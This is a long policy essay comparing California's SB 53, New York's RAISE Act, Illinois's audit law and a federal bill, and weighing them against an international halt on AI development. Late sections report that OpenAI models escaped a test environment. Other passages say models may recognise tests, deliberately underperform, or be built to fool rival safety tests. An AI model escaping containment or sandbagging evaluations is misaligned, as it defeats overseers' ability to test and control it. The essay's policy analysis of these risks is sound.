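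Even perfect checking would not help if the commitments were worthless. A large company could publish a framework that in effect admits it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Wiener had conceded a few weeks earlier that a company could publish such a weak framework, but he trusted public criticism to prevent it. ARI did not share that trust and wanted federal agencies to be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, which could develop from the industry's best current practice.

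ARI presented the RAISE Act as a better example because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The June text included both provisions, but the current act includes neither.

ARI claimed that SB 53 does not require a company to do anything to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in public use. The statute itself contains no such requirement, but a company that promised in its framework to act on such a discovery could be fined for failing to do so.

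ARI also objected that Congress is slower to update laws than California's legislature, which explains how the same text could be acceptable as state law but harmful as federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, and under SB 53 a state agency must recommend changes to the law's main definitions annually. If the law falls behind the technology, legislators can amend it. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree that the law should change. ARI therefore wanted any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, what a framework must contain and which incidents companies must report.

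Finally, ARI wanted federal experts to have the legal authority to respond if the government learned that a catastrophe was about to happen, and to plan for this in advance, because disclosure, audits and formal standards all take time. ARI did not specify what the experts should be able to order, so it is unclear whether it would have let them shut a model down.

OpenAI's blueprint, published seven months later, would meet some of these demands. The table compares the two, though OpenAI did not write the blueprint in response to ARI.

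| What ARI wanted | SB 53 | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on whether companies keep their commitments | Nothing systematic | Yearly independent audits, and a federal evaluation before release |
| Minimum standards | None; each company writes its own framework | Partly: a duty to implement appropriate safeguards, with CAISI developing standards |
| An agency that can update the rules | No; a state agency can only recommend changes | Partly: CAISI could take on new responsibilities, but OpenAI names nobody who could change which companies the law covers |
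| Emergency powers | None | None; CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release |

### The case for staying narrow

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, saw SB 53's modesty as its main virtue. Its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* calls the law a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. It argues that experts have not yet agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, so a legislature that wrote detailed rules would be guessing. Disclosure, in its view, leaves companies free to experiment and gives the state information to write better rules later, based on risks that have appeared.

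That last step works only if the danger shows itself in smaller ways before a catastrophe, which halt advocates were unwilling to count on.

Reason Foundation also criticized California's computing threshold. It estimated that AI algorithms often become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, after four years developers could match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computing power. The new model would fall far below the threshold, while the law would still cover older, less efficient models. The largest companies would probably remain covered because they also keep increasing the computing power they use, but a competitor that built an equally capable model with less computing power might not be.

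Reason Foundation also feared that reporting could become a formality and that useful warnings might disappear in "bureaucratic sludge", because large developers have to send summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months even if nothing has changed. The law partly avoids this by letting a company set another reasonable schedule. Phillips-Robins and Singer were far more enthusiastic about regulation, but they had much the same concern about reports that nobody knows how to use.

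A third worry, that companies would face a dozen different definitions of a frontier model, has mostly faded. When Reason Foundation raised it, New York's bill also used training costs to decide which models it covered, and a Michigan bill relied on spending alone. New York has since adopted California's definition.

Reason Foundation treated the law as an experiment that could fail. It thought other states should follow California if the reports revealed useful patterns. But it feared that if the reports became checklists, legislators might conclude that transparency does not work and turn to "heavier tools", some of which ARI already wanted.

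### A floor or the final scope?

Few in this camp argued that SB 53 was all the regulation frontier AI would ever need. Even Reason Foundation expected California to keep updating the law. Members of the camp disagreed about how much more regulation should follow and whether states or Congress should enact it.

Some were already asking for more when the laws passed. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 "a step forward" but wanted more meaningful reporting, stronger minimum standards for risk and technically sound third-party evaluations. He also noted that its penalties were weak even compared with the EU AI Act's. In New York, Bores said that the RAISE Act had "raised the floor" for AI safety laws and prepared the way for further legislation. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Andrews that both laws should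 be "the starting point, not the finish line". Anthropic used the word "foundation", and its June 2026 plan suggests that it was sincere.

Reason Foundation, by contrast, wanted the law to stay narrow even as its definitions changed. Meta's brief praise for balance fits that view, but also several others. The sponsors' views are harder to classify, because people celebrating a compromise rarely discuss what they gave up. Encode praised the law's "adaptability and flexible framework", which leaves room for stronger rules without asking for them.

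OpenAI's position depended on which government it was addressing. It told Congress that the state laws were only a foundation. It told the states to keep to a short list of common elements, and proposed that Congress eventually take over regulation from them. Lehane's list offered no support for restoring New York's bar on unsafe releases. The August request to California shows that OpenAI would make an exception when an incident exposed a gap, but it asked for monitoring and security, not for any power to stop a release.

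Those who wanted a floor saw preemption as the main danger. Wiener agreed that 50 different sets of rules would be "not ideal" and said he would welcome a good federal law, but he feared a "watered-down ineffective law" that also stopped states from doing better. By August 2026, Brundage had less patience with the companies. He pointed out in the Guardian that some of those now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

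## Do weak laws lead to stronger ones?

Incrementalists defended SB 53 partly by arguing that it could lead to stronger laws. A law that makes later ones easier to pass may be worth a good deal even if it never prevents a disaster itself. But if SB 53 makes stronger laws harder to pass, halt advocates have reason to regret it even if its provisions are harmless.

A weak law could lead to stronger ones in several ways. A state that requires safety frameworks has established that it may regulate frontier developers. Its lawmakers have written definitions that others can copy, its officials learn to read the companies' reports, and its campaigners can show donors and politicians that they can win. The reports might also reveal something alarming enough to make the public want stricter rules.

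But after a weak law passes, legislators may feel they have dealt with AI and can move on, which Dickens called regulation fatigue. Campaigners may have used up the favours they could ask for. Companies can cite their compliance as evidence that they behave responsibly. And Congress could copy the weak text into federal law and bar states from going further.

Three staff members of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gave a historical example in a 2025 essay for Tech Policy Press. In 2019, while campaigners were calling for bans on police use of facial recognition, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began to support mild versions of it. Washington state then passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of banning police use. The three feared that a federal AI disclosure law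 would work the same way, although they considered disclosure itself "necessary, and urgent".

The example shows companies using a mild bill to compete with a strict one, but it doesn't show that the mild law prevented stricter rules later. King County, which contains Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2021. The state law left the county free to do so, which a federal AI law might not. The comparison also fits New York better than California, because Hochul had a stricter bill awaiting her signature and agreed to replace it, while Newsom had no stricter bill to choose when he signed SB 53.

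### Small requests and large ones

Psychologists have studied for decades whether small commitments lead to larger ones, a tendency they call the foot-in-the-door effect. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in front of their houses. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those whom another researcher had asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small favour start to see themselves as people who support such causes.

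Later experiments found weaker effects. They typically assigned people at random to receive either a small request followed by a larger one or only the larger one, then compared how many in each group agreed to the larger request. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, a meta-analysis of these experiments by Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983), found a small but real effect, though nearly half the studies found no effect or the reverse. Later meta-analyses mostly put the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the larger one between 0.1 and 0.2. If the two groups are the same size and half of all participants agree, a correlation of 0.15 means that the small request raises agreement from 42.5 to 57.5 per cent.

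There is also evidence for the opposite tactic of making a large request first. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to chaperone young offenders on a day trip to the zoo, and 17 per cent agreed. Among students first asked to commit to two years of weekly counselling, which they all refused, half agreed to the zoo trip. California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53 looks more like this than like a foot in the door, because Newsom vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill and signed a weaker one a year later.

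An experiment on policy rather than favours is more worrying for incrementalists. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) told some participants about a mild measure that would enrol households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. This made them less willing to support a carbon tax, and the result held in a sample of people involved in policymaking. The researchers thought the mild measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the measure would achieve. If this carries over to AI, campaigners do less damage to support for stronger laws by calling SB 53 a small first step than by calling it a landmark.

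These studies provide little evidence about legislatures. In the foot-in-the-door experiments, the same person receives both requests, usually within days, and nobody is paid to argue against the second one. A legislature's members change between votes, and its decisions depend on party leaders, lobbyists and the time left in the session. A legislature also has no self-image to keep consistent, although individual members may. The research gives a reason to take both effects seriously, but it cannot show which is larger for AI laws.

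### Sequencing in climate and drug regulation

Research on climate policy is closer to the subject. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Jonas Meckling and colleagues, 2015) argued that governments often succeed in pricing carbon only after years of subsidising or requiring renewable energy. The early policies create companies and workers who profit from cleaner power and then lobby for stricter rules. Michael Pahle and colleagues (2018) developed this into a general account in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency*, using Germany and California as cases. In their view, an early policy helps if it removes an obstacle to a later one, such as high costs, powerful groups that stand to lose, weak institutions or the fear that other countries will do nothing.

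By that standard, SB 53 is a poor first step in one respect, because it doesn't fund an industry that would want stricter AI laws, the way a solar subsidy funds one that wants more climate policy. It might still strengthen institutions, but it gives California's disaster agency reports to read and no power to write rules. An audit requirement would do more, because it would create a profession whose income depends on AI safety rules. The research is also limited because it draws on Germany and California, which both tightened their climate policies. We would learn more about sequencing from a sample that also included places where a mild policy wasn't followed by a stronger one.

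American drug law, which the Future of Life Institute often compares with AI regulation, is a good example of a weak law leading to stronger ones. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt largely with honest labelling. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. No law required the company that sold it to test it. Federal officials could seize it only because its label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, it required proof that drugs worked.

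Both camps could use this history. Because of the labelling law, the government already had inspectors, chemists and a legal basis for acting when the disaster came, as incrementalists would hope. But the strict law came only after 32 years and a mass poisoning, and MIRI's central argument is that an equivalent AI disaster might leave nobody to legislate afterwards.

A weak federal law can instead last for decades, as happened with chemical regulation. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, and in 1991 a court overturned the government's attempt to use it to ban most asbestos products. The law was widely regarded as ineffective, yet Congress didn't rewrite its main provisions until 2016. This history is a reason to worry more about a federal version of SB 53 than about the original.

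### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois went further than California and New York in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin a year later.

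Illinois lawmakers built most of the act from the two earlier laws. Its computing and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk match California's. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, match New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that has become a national standard in practice, because the largest developers operate in all three states.

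The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The act requires the developer to follow its own framework, so much of the audit involves comparing what the company promised with what it did. The auditor must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

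The auditor does not have to test what a model can do or judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) therefore calls the requirement relatively modest. A company could pass by following a framework that would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The center also warns that several companies' frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. A company that wants an easy audit therefore has an incentive to use more such phrases.

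The companies also choose and pay their auditors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI expects a race to the bottom, with auditors competing to cause their clients the least trouble. The act requires "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards, but it gives no state agency explicit power to define either. Bullock blames the limited capacity of any state government more than the drafting. The NYU center is more hopeful that the requirement will create the missing expertise, and suggests the state could publish non-binding guidance on what a good audit involves.

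Even so, the audit closes part of the gap ARI criticized in SB 53, and it begins two years earlier than the audits Wiener dropped would have. Any pro-halt critic who feared that a weak California law would stop other legislatures from requiring earlier audits was wrong about Illinois.

The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously in late May, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported, with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Build American AI, a campaign group tied to a super PAC funded by donors from OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, supported the bill, but only after it had passed.

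Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had also backed the California and New York laws, called the act "the next step in AI safety". He said safety advocates would not accept weak federal rules in exchange for preemption of state laws, and that they had "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Supporters of a stricter state law can demand more before giving it up. In the same article, Transformer concluded that any federal deal would now have to include third-party audits.

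Illinois lawmakers wrote a version of this idea into the act. All three states let a developer comply by following a federal standard that state officials accept as equivalent, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. Congress can still override the whole act, regardless of what Illinois would accept. Illinois also barred its own cities from regulating AI, much as the state's campaigners fear Congress will do to Illinois.

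### New York moves the other way

New York is evidence that weak laws don't reliably lead to stronger ones. Its legislature had already passed a tougher bill when Newsom signed SB 53 in California. Hochul could have cited California's law as proof that regulation was politically safe, but she used it as replacement text for New York's bill, and lawmakers gave up the ban on unsafe releases.

SB 53 seems to have limited how strict New York's law could be. It gave Governor Hochul a respectable alternative that she could present as harmonisation rather than retreat. The stricter text might not have survived anyway, because she faced heavy lobbying and might have vetoed the bill or demanded some other weakening. But for halt advocates who want to argue that SB 53 did harm, New York is better evidence than any theory about legislative fatigue.

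The retreat fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state AI bills and finds that the strictest failed while the ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Michigan's bill requires audits but was not close to passing, and a Massachusetts bill makes them optional. This supports part of the AI Now writers' complaint. The states have largely agreed on rules that the leading companies were already close to meeting, and Illinois's audit is the main exception.

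### The federal bargain

On 4 June 2026, eight days after the Illinois House vote, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would impose federal transparency rules and audits on frontier developers. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

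Bullock points out that parts of the draft's transparency section copy SB 53 almost word for word. The draft would also have let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for safety frameworks, a power no Californian official has. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and made it a regulator with authority over auditors.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls the audits the draft's best section. Unlike auditors in Illinois, the draft's auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate and, if not, what the company should do differently. The table compares the two.

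| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act, June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that the developer follows its own framework | Yes | Yes |
| Checks that the precautions are adequate | No | Yes |
| Who can be an auditor | An independent body with "demonstrated competence" | Only organisations that CAISI licenses |
| Who can write detailed rules for audits | No agency has explicit power | CAISI |
| After a bad audit | The developer publishes the report and may face fines for breaking the act | The auditor recommends changes, but the developer has no clear duty to make them |
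| Effect on stricter state laws | Leaves other states free to pass them | Blocks those on AI development for three years |

An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would make companies do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. That would have gone further than the state laws, which never let an outsider overrule a company's judgement of what is safe.

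AI safety advocates disagreed about whether to take the deal. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, argued for it because the federal government needed to start building the expertise to govern AI, and waiting for a Democratic Congress to pass something better would delay that. Bullock made the same case in more detail, arguing that AI could create extremely serious national security problems within ten years and possibly within two. Bullock said that only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to handle them, and that it cannot acquire the necessary skill in a few months once a crisis begins. Bullock added that even a badly run programme would leave legal powers in place that a later administration could use.

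Even someone with short timelines could accept this argument for weak laws. It resembles the reasons the MIRI Technical Governance Team gave on its blog for welcoming the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Bullock also singles out that bill as one of the few serious federal proposals.

ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the draft. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling", ArcaMax reported. Others also objected to the substance. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A commission of House Democrats said the plan "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

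Bullock was in between. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought that as written it was worse than nothing because it would remove too much state law. The draft defined "development" to include training a model and deciding, before release, whether it was safe enough to deploy. Bullock thought courts would judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. On that reasoning, the draft would probably have blocked some child safety rules for chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train models. It would probably also have stopped New York from restoring its bar on unsafe releases, since complying would require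 a developer to change its decision before deployment.

But Bullock was mainly concerned about the laws that states had not yet written. The three existing acts were supposed to be a foundation, and as the risks became harder to deny, states would probably pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that had been unrealistic in 2026. Because states had found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, a federal deal might keep the 2026 rules in place long after they had become inadequate. Bullock would have accepted a trade that replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones, and thought that most of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral.

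### Where the bill stands

The sponsors answered some of these objections. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the draft. Obernolte's office says the bill would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size. It would also set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

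In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the revisions but still concluded that the bill gave up too much. The override of state laws would take effect at once, while the new auditing market would take years to set up, leaving little oversight from either the states or the auditors in the meantime. The sponsors had also dropped the three-year limit, so the override would be permanent. ARI worried that loose drafting could extend it to laws protecting patients and consumers, and noted that employees would have no protected way to report violations.

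The bill would let the developer of a dangerous model decide first whether the benefits of releasing it outweigh the risks, but it would also give the government a way to halt deployment. No state law now in force does this, and OpenAI's blueprint didn't include it either. Halt advocates would want the power to cover training too, but this is still a large change from SB 53.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity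 costs.

Transformer had predicted this in June. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the elections. Republican leaders were also sceptical, and some senior members thought even the draft's override of state laws was too narrow. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The next Congress may want stricter rules, but President Trump could veto them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance to pass light-touch regulation instead. That could produce the result ARI fears most, a federal law similar to SB 53 that bars states from going further.

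### What made the later laws stronger?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, American politicians became willing to propose considerably stronger requirements. In the summer of 2025, for example, Obernolte supported a moratorium on state AI laws while offering essentially nothing in return. By May 2026 he was open to mandatory transparency, though he seemed to rule out safety standards. His June draft included audits of whether precautions were adequate, and in July he co-sponsored a bill that would let the government halt a release.

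An incrementalist could see this as weak laws leading to stronger ones, with each state law increasing what Congress must concede to preempt the states. That can be only part of the explanation, because Obernolte and Trahan had negotiated for months and can hardly have written their section on audits in response to a vote in Illinois eight days earlier, though they may have followed the bill's progress. Trahan gave a different reason for supporting the draft, the April announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws with unprecedented skill.

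Mythos also changed the White House's position, though no weak federal law had preceded the change. Until April the administration had mostly tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In June it set up a voluntary programme to test new models before release. On 12 June it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. This intervention was much stronger than anything the transparency laws allow, and it relied on powers designed for other purposes. Bullock writes that the danger apparently caught the government by surprise, so California's reporting rules don't seem to have prepared anyone in Washington.

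OpenAI's models caused a second alarm in July when they escaped from a test environment. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited the escape as the kind of incident companies should not keep to themselves. Her colleague Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "only the first step".

Illinois is harder to interpret. Its audit proposal predated the alarm about Mythos. ARI had mentioned a bill of this kind there in November 2025, and advocates had already tried to get audits into both earlier laws. The alarm may still explain why audits could pass in May 2026 after failing in 2025. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic, already bound by SB 53, had little to lose from an audit of promises they were legally obliged to keep. If so, SB 53 made a stronger law easier to pass,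 because the companies best able to block it had less reason to oppose it.

New York's experience counts against a strong version of this theory. Its lawmakers weakened their own act in March 2026, when SB 53 had already been in force for almost three months. A stronger law came only after Mythos, a frightening new model, appeared. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are so few cases and Illinois and New York differ in many other ways, including how hard their governors pushed for concessions.

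Illinois also had no frontier safety law to strengthen. Its legislators went straight to requiring audits, which neither California nor New York had added to its own law as of July 2026. The foot-in-the-door effect cannot explain the Illinois vote, because the legislators had never agreed to a smaller request. The earlier laws instead gave Illinois a text to work from, campaigners who had already won twice, and companies that had already adapted.

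Illinois lawmakers and the drafters in Congress copied SB 53's wording. This saved time and probably reduced opposition, but it also meant that the later laws inherited SB 53's basic design, in which the company writes its own safety rules. There is little sign so far that SB 53 increased demand for stricter regulation. Mythos and the July escape explain that demand at least as well. There is equally little sign of regulation fatigue, since many politicians wanted to do more within a year.

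The fear of a federal ceiling remains untested because Congress has not passed one. Of the possible harms, a ceiling would also be the hardest to undo. States barred from regulating frontier developers would have to wait for Congress to act again, whereas a legislature that has only lost interest in AI can regain it after the next incident.

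## Do domestic transparency laws help or hinder an international halt?

Even if a federal law let the government block a dangerous release, developers in other countries could carry on. Halt advocates therefore judge domestic laws partly by whether they bring an international agreement closer. Many people instead think a worldwide halt is too hard and that governments should start with something easier, such as mandatory safety tests.

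### Is stopping AI easier than regulating it?

David Krueger thinks the opposite, that stopping AI is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level than regulating it. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about the risks of AI, according to his Common Dreams author profile, *David Krueger*. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, he sets politics aside and asks which policy would work once governments had adopted it. By "stopping" he means a treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI computing hardware.

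He compares this with a US-China agreement that lets some AI development continue. Each government would need to be sure that nobody was using much of the world's computing power for forbidden purposes. While factories keep making chips, a country could divert a few shipments or build a secret factory. If a shipment went missing, the other side would have to decide whether it was an accident, and the dispute could escalate to war.

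The two governments would also have to agree on what the chips may be used for. A common proposal would allow existing models but ban further training. Krueger objects that developers can make a model more powerful without training it, by giving it better tools, and can break a forbidden task into permitted requests. If the agreement instead allowed new models that passed safety tests, both sides would have to trust the tests. Krueger says that no set of tests can show a model won't "go rogue", and that each country could design its models to fool the other's tests.

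Finally, he argues that a country that still had its chips could become a threat within months by training a new model, or within days by fine-tuning an old one. If it first had to rebuild the chip industry, other countries would probably have years to negotiate.

One reader of the forum copy of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* questioned Krueger's decision to set politics aside. The reader argued that breaking an agreement is as political as refusing to sign one, and asked why only the first should count as a difficulty. Krueger admitted that he had not fully worked this out, and suggested imagining that we can choose the policy but cannot control how people behave afterwards. The reader replied that someone could still sensibly prefer regulation if its other advantages outweighed the difficulty of enforcing it. That seems right, and since politics is the main obstacle to a halt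 today, Krueger's argument cannot settle what campaigners should ask for first.

It isn't an argument against SB 53 either, because Krueger is comparing two kinds of international agreement and SB 53 is a state disclosure law. In a paragraph he added later, he wrote that he does not see stopping as opposed to other regulation. He thinks a halt would let countries regulate according to their own values without worrying about falling behind.

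### The reply, and a path through safety cases

Krueger added that paragraph after a reply from David Manheim, who largely agreed with him about stopping but thought Krueger had picked an unnecessary fight. Manheim argued that treaties, regulations and research can be complements, though he did not claim that most regulation is useful. In his view, national law is the right place to deal with fraud, discrimination and liability, where countries have little reason to harmonise their rules. He thought no country could end a race between great powers by regulating only itself, but that domestic laws can still help with a treaty, because a government that already requires audits and pays for enforcement has some of the abilities it needs to carry one out.

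A commenter on the reply gave domestic law a much bigger role. The commenter proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, with a standard that would rise as models gained more dangerous abilities. A developer without a convincing safety case could not release its model and eventually could not train it. California could go first, other countries could follow, and international coordination could grow from the shared practice. The commenter also thought American companies were driving the race, so rules that bound them would matter most.

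State laws would amount to a conditional halt if they required developers to argue that their models are safe and let officials reject those arguments. SB 53 falls far short of this, since it neither requires large developers to make such an argument nor lets any official reject what they submit. New York's repealed ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk came closer, because a company defending a release in court would have needed something like a safety case.

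Krueger's doubts about testing also apply here. A reader who made a similar proposal under Krueger's post answered that a strong safety case cannot rest on a few tests, because models may recognise a test or deliberately underperform. The reader thought this was a reason to demand more of companies, but a halt advocate might conclude that no company could honestly meet the standard, in which case requiring it would have the same result as a halt.

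### What a halt would require

MIRI considers a halt the only one of its four scenarios without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describe what a halt treaty might contain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They offer their draft as an example for negotiators to change. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement.

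The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to disclose their code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The duties in California's SB 53 begin at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, so the draft would ban training any model the law covers.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, developers could match a 10^26 model with 10^24 operations in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable methods, a restriction they say they regret but consider necessary.

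Governments would also have to find the chips. Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards.

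To catch cheating, governments would use satellite images, electricity data, sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. The paper suggests that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, which would make interviewing them practical. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

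The draft is more permissive than Krueger's plan because it leaves the chips in existence. It acknowledges that a country could then break out quickly, and accepts this risk to preserve the use of current AI. The commenter who favoured safety cases objected that the draft might still miss training spread over many small sites, although its limits on the memory in unmonitored clusters are meant to prevent that.

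### What the state laws supply

The table compares the draft's main requirements with the two laws. Neither legislature was trying to prepare for a treaty, so the gaps are not failures by the laws' own standards.

| What the draft treaty needs | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on large training runs | None | None |
| Notice and approval before smaller runs | None; reports are due at release | None; developers file ownership details, not training plans |
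| A register of chips and control of their production | None | None |
| Limits on research | None | None |
| Inspectors with access to code, data and facilities | None; the state receives companies' own summaries | None; the state receives companies' own summaries |
| Officials who understand the models | Some experience from reading reports | More potential: a dedicated office, funded by developers, that can write rules |
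| Legal definitions | A threshold based on training computation, reviewed every year | Nearly the same definitions |
| Protected insiders | Some safety staff | None in the act |
| Enforcement between states | None; fines on companies of up to $1 million | None; fines on companies of up to $3 million |

Three things in the table could carry over to a treaty. The first is official expertise. The draft lists steps that governments could take immediately, including confidential reporting from AI companies to senior officials and a federal team to assess models. SB 53 creates a confidential channel, but the reports go to California's disaster agency. The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) allows the state to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government. The clause does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use, which would reveal the most about unreleased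 models.

People can support building expertise early without wanting a halt. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect the benefits of advanced AI to outweigh its risks and warn against overregulating it now. But they also argue that governments are slow to learn how to regulate, as Bullock did about the federal bill, so they want to begin with reporting rules, whistleblower protection and definitions that officials can update. Washington would need the same regulatory abilities if it ever agreed to a halt.

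The form of the legal definitions would carry over to a treaty, since both states classify models by the computation used to train them, as the draft treaty does. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions yearly and must consider international standards and whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. A treaty would depend on that kind of verification, though it would use a much lower threshold and attach very different consequences to crossing it.

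Whistleblower protections would carry over least well. The draft relies on whistleblowers to reveal hidden chips and secret research. SB 53's whistleblower section would not cover a data centre technician who noticed undeclared chips, and it makes no provision for reporting to a foreign or international inspector.

Neither law covers hardware. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would not reassure a Chinese government worried about a secret American state project. Enforcement of a treaty within the United States would more likely build on federal powers than on state fines. For example, the export controls used against Anthropic that June kept its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models suspended for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

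Scher and colleagues also sketch how countries might reach their proposed treaty in stages, though they call this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first share information about AI developments. Later they would exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. Reports under SB 53 could help American officials describe what those systems can do, but officials would need other sources for the hardware and data centre locations that the exchange would also cover.

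The laws could conceivably make a halt harder. If people came to define "frontier" as 10^26 operations, a limit of 10^24 might look extreme to those who had never considered the reasons for it. There is no sign of this so far. Preemption, the main fear of those who want stricter state laws, matters less for a halt treaty, because Congress would have to pass new national rules to implement one anyway.

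### Do domestic rules make a country more credible?

A country that already regulates its own companies may find it easier to ask others to do the same, and the Hawley-Blumenthal post expressed hope that a federal law would have this effect. The history of ozone regulation gives the idea some support. The United States banned most aerosol uses of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol restricted them internationally. But domestic law can also follow a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, after the United States had ratified it, and amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol.

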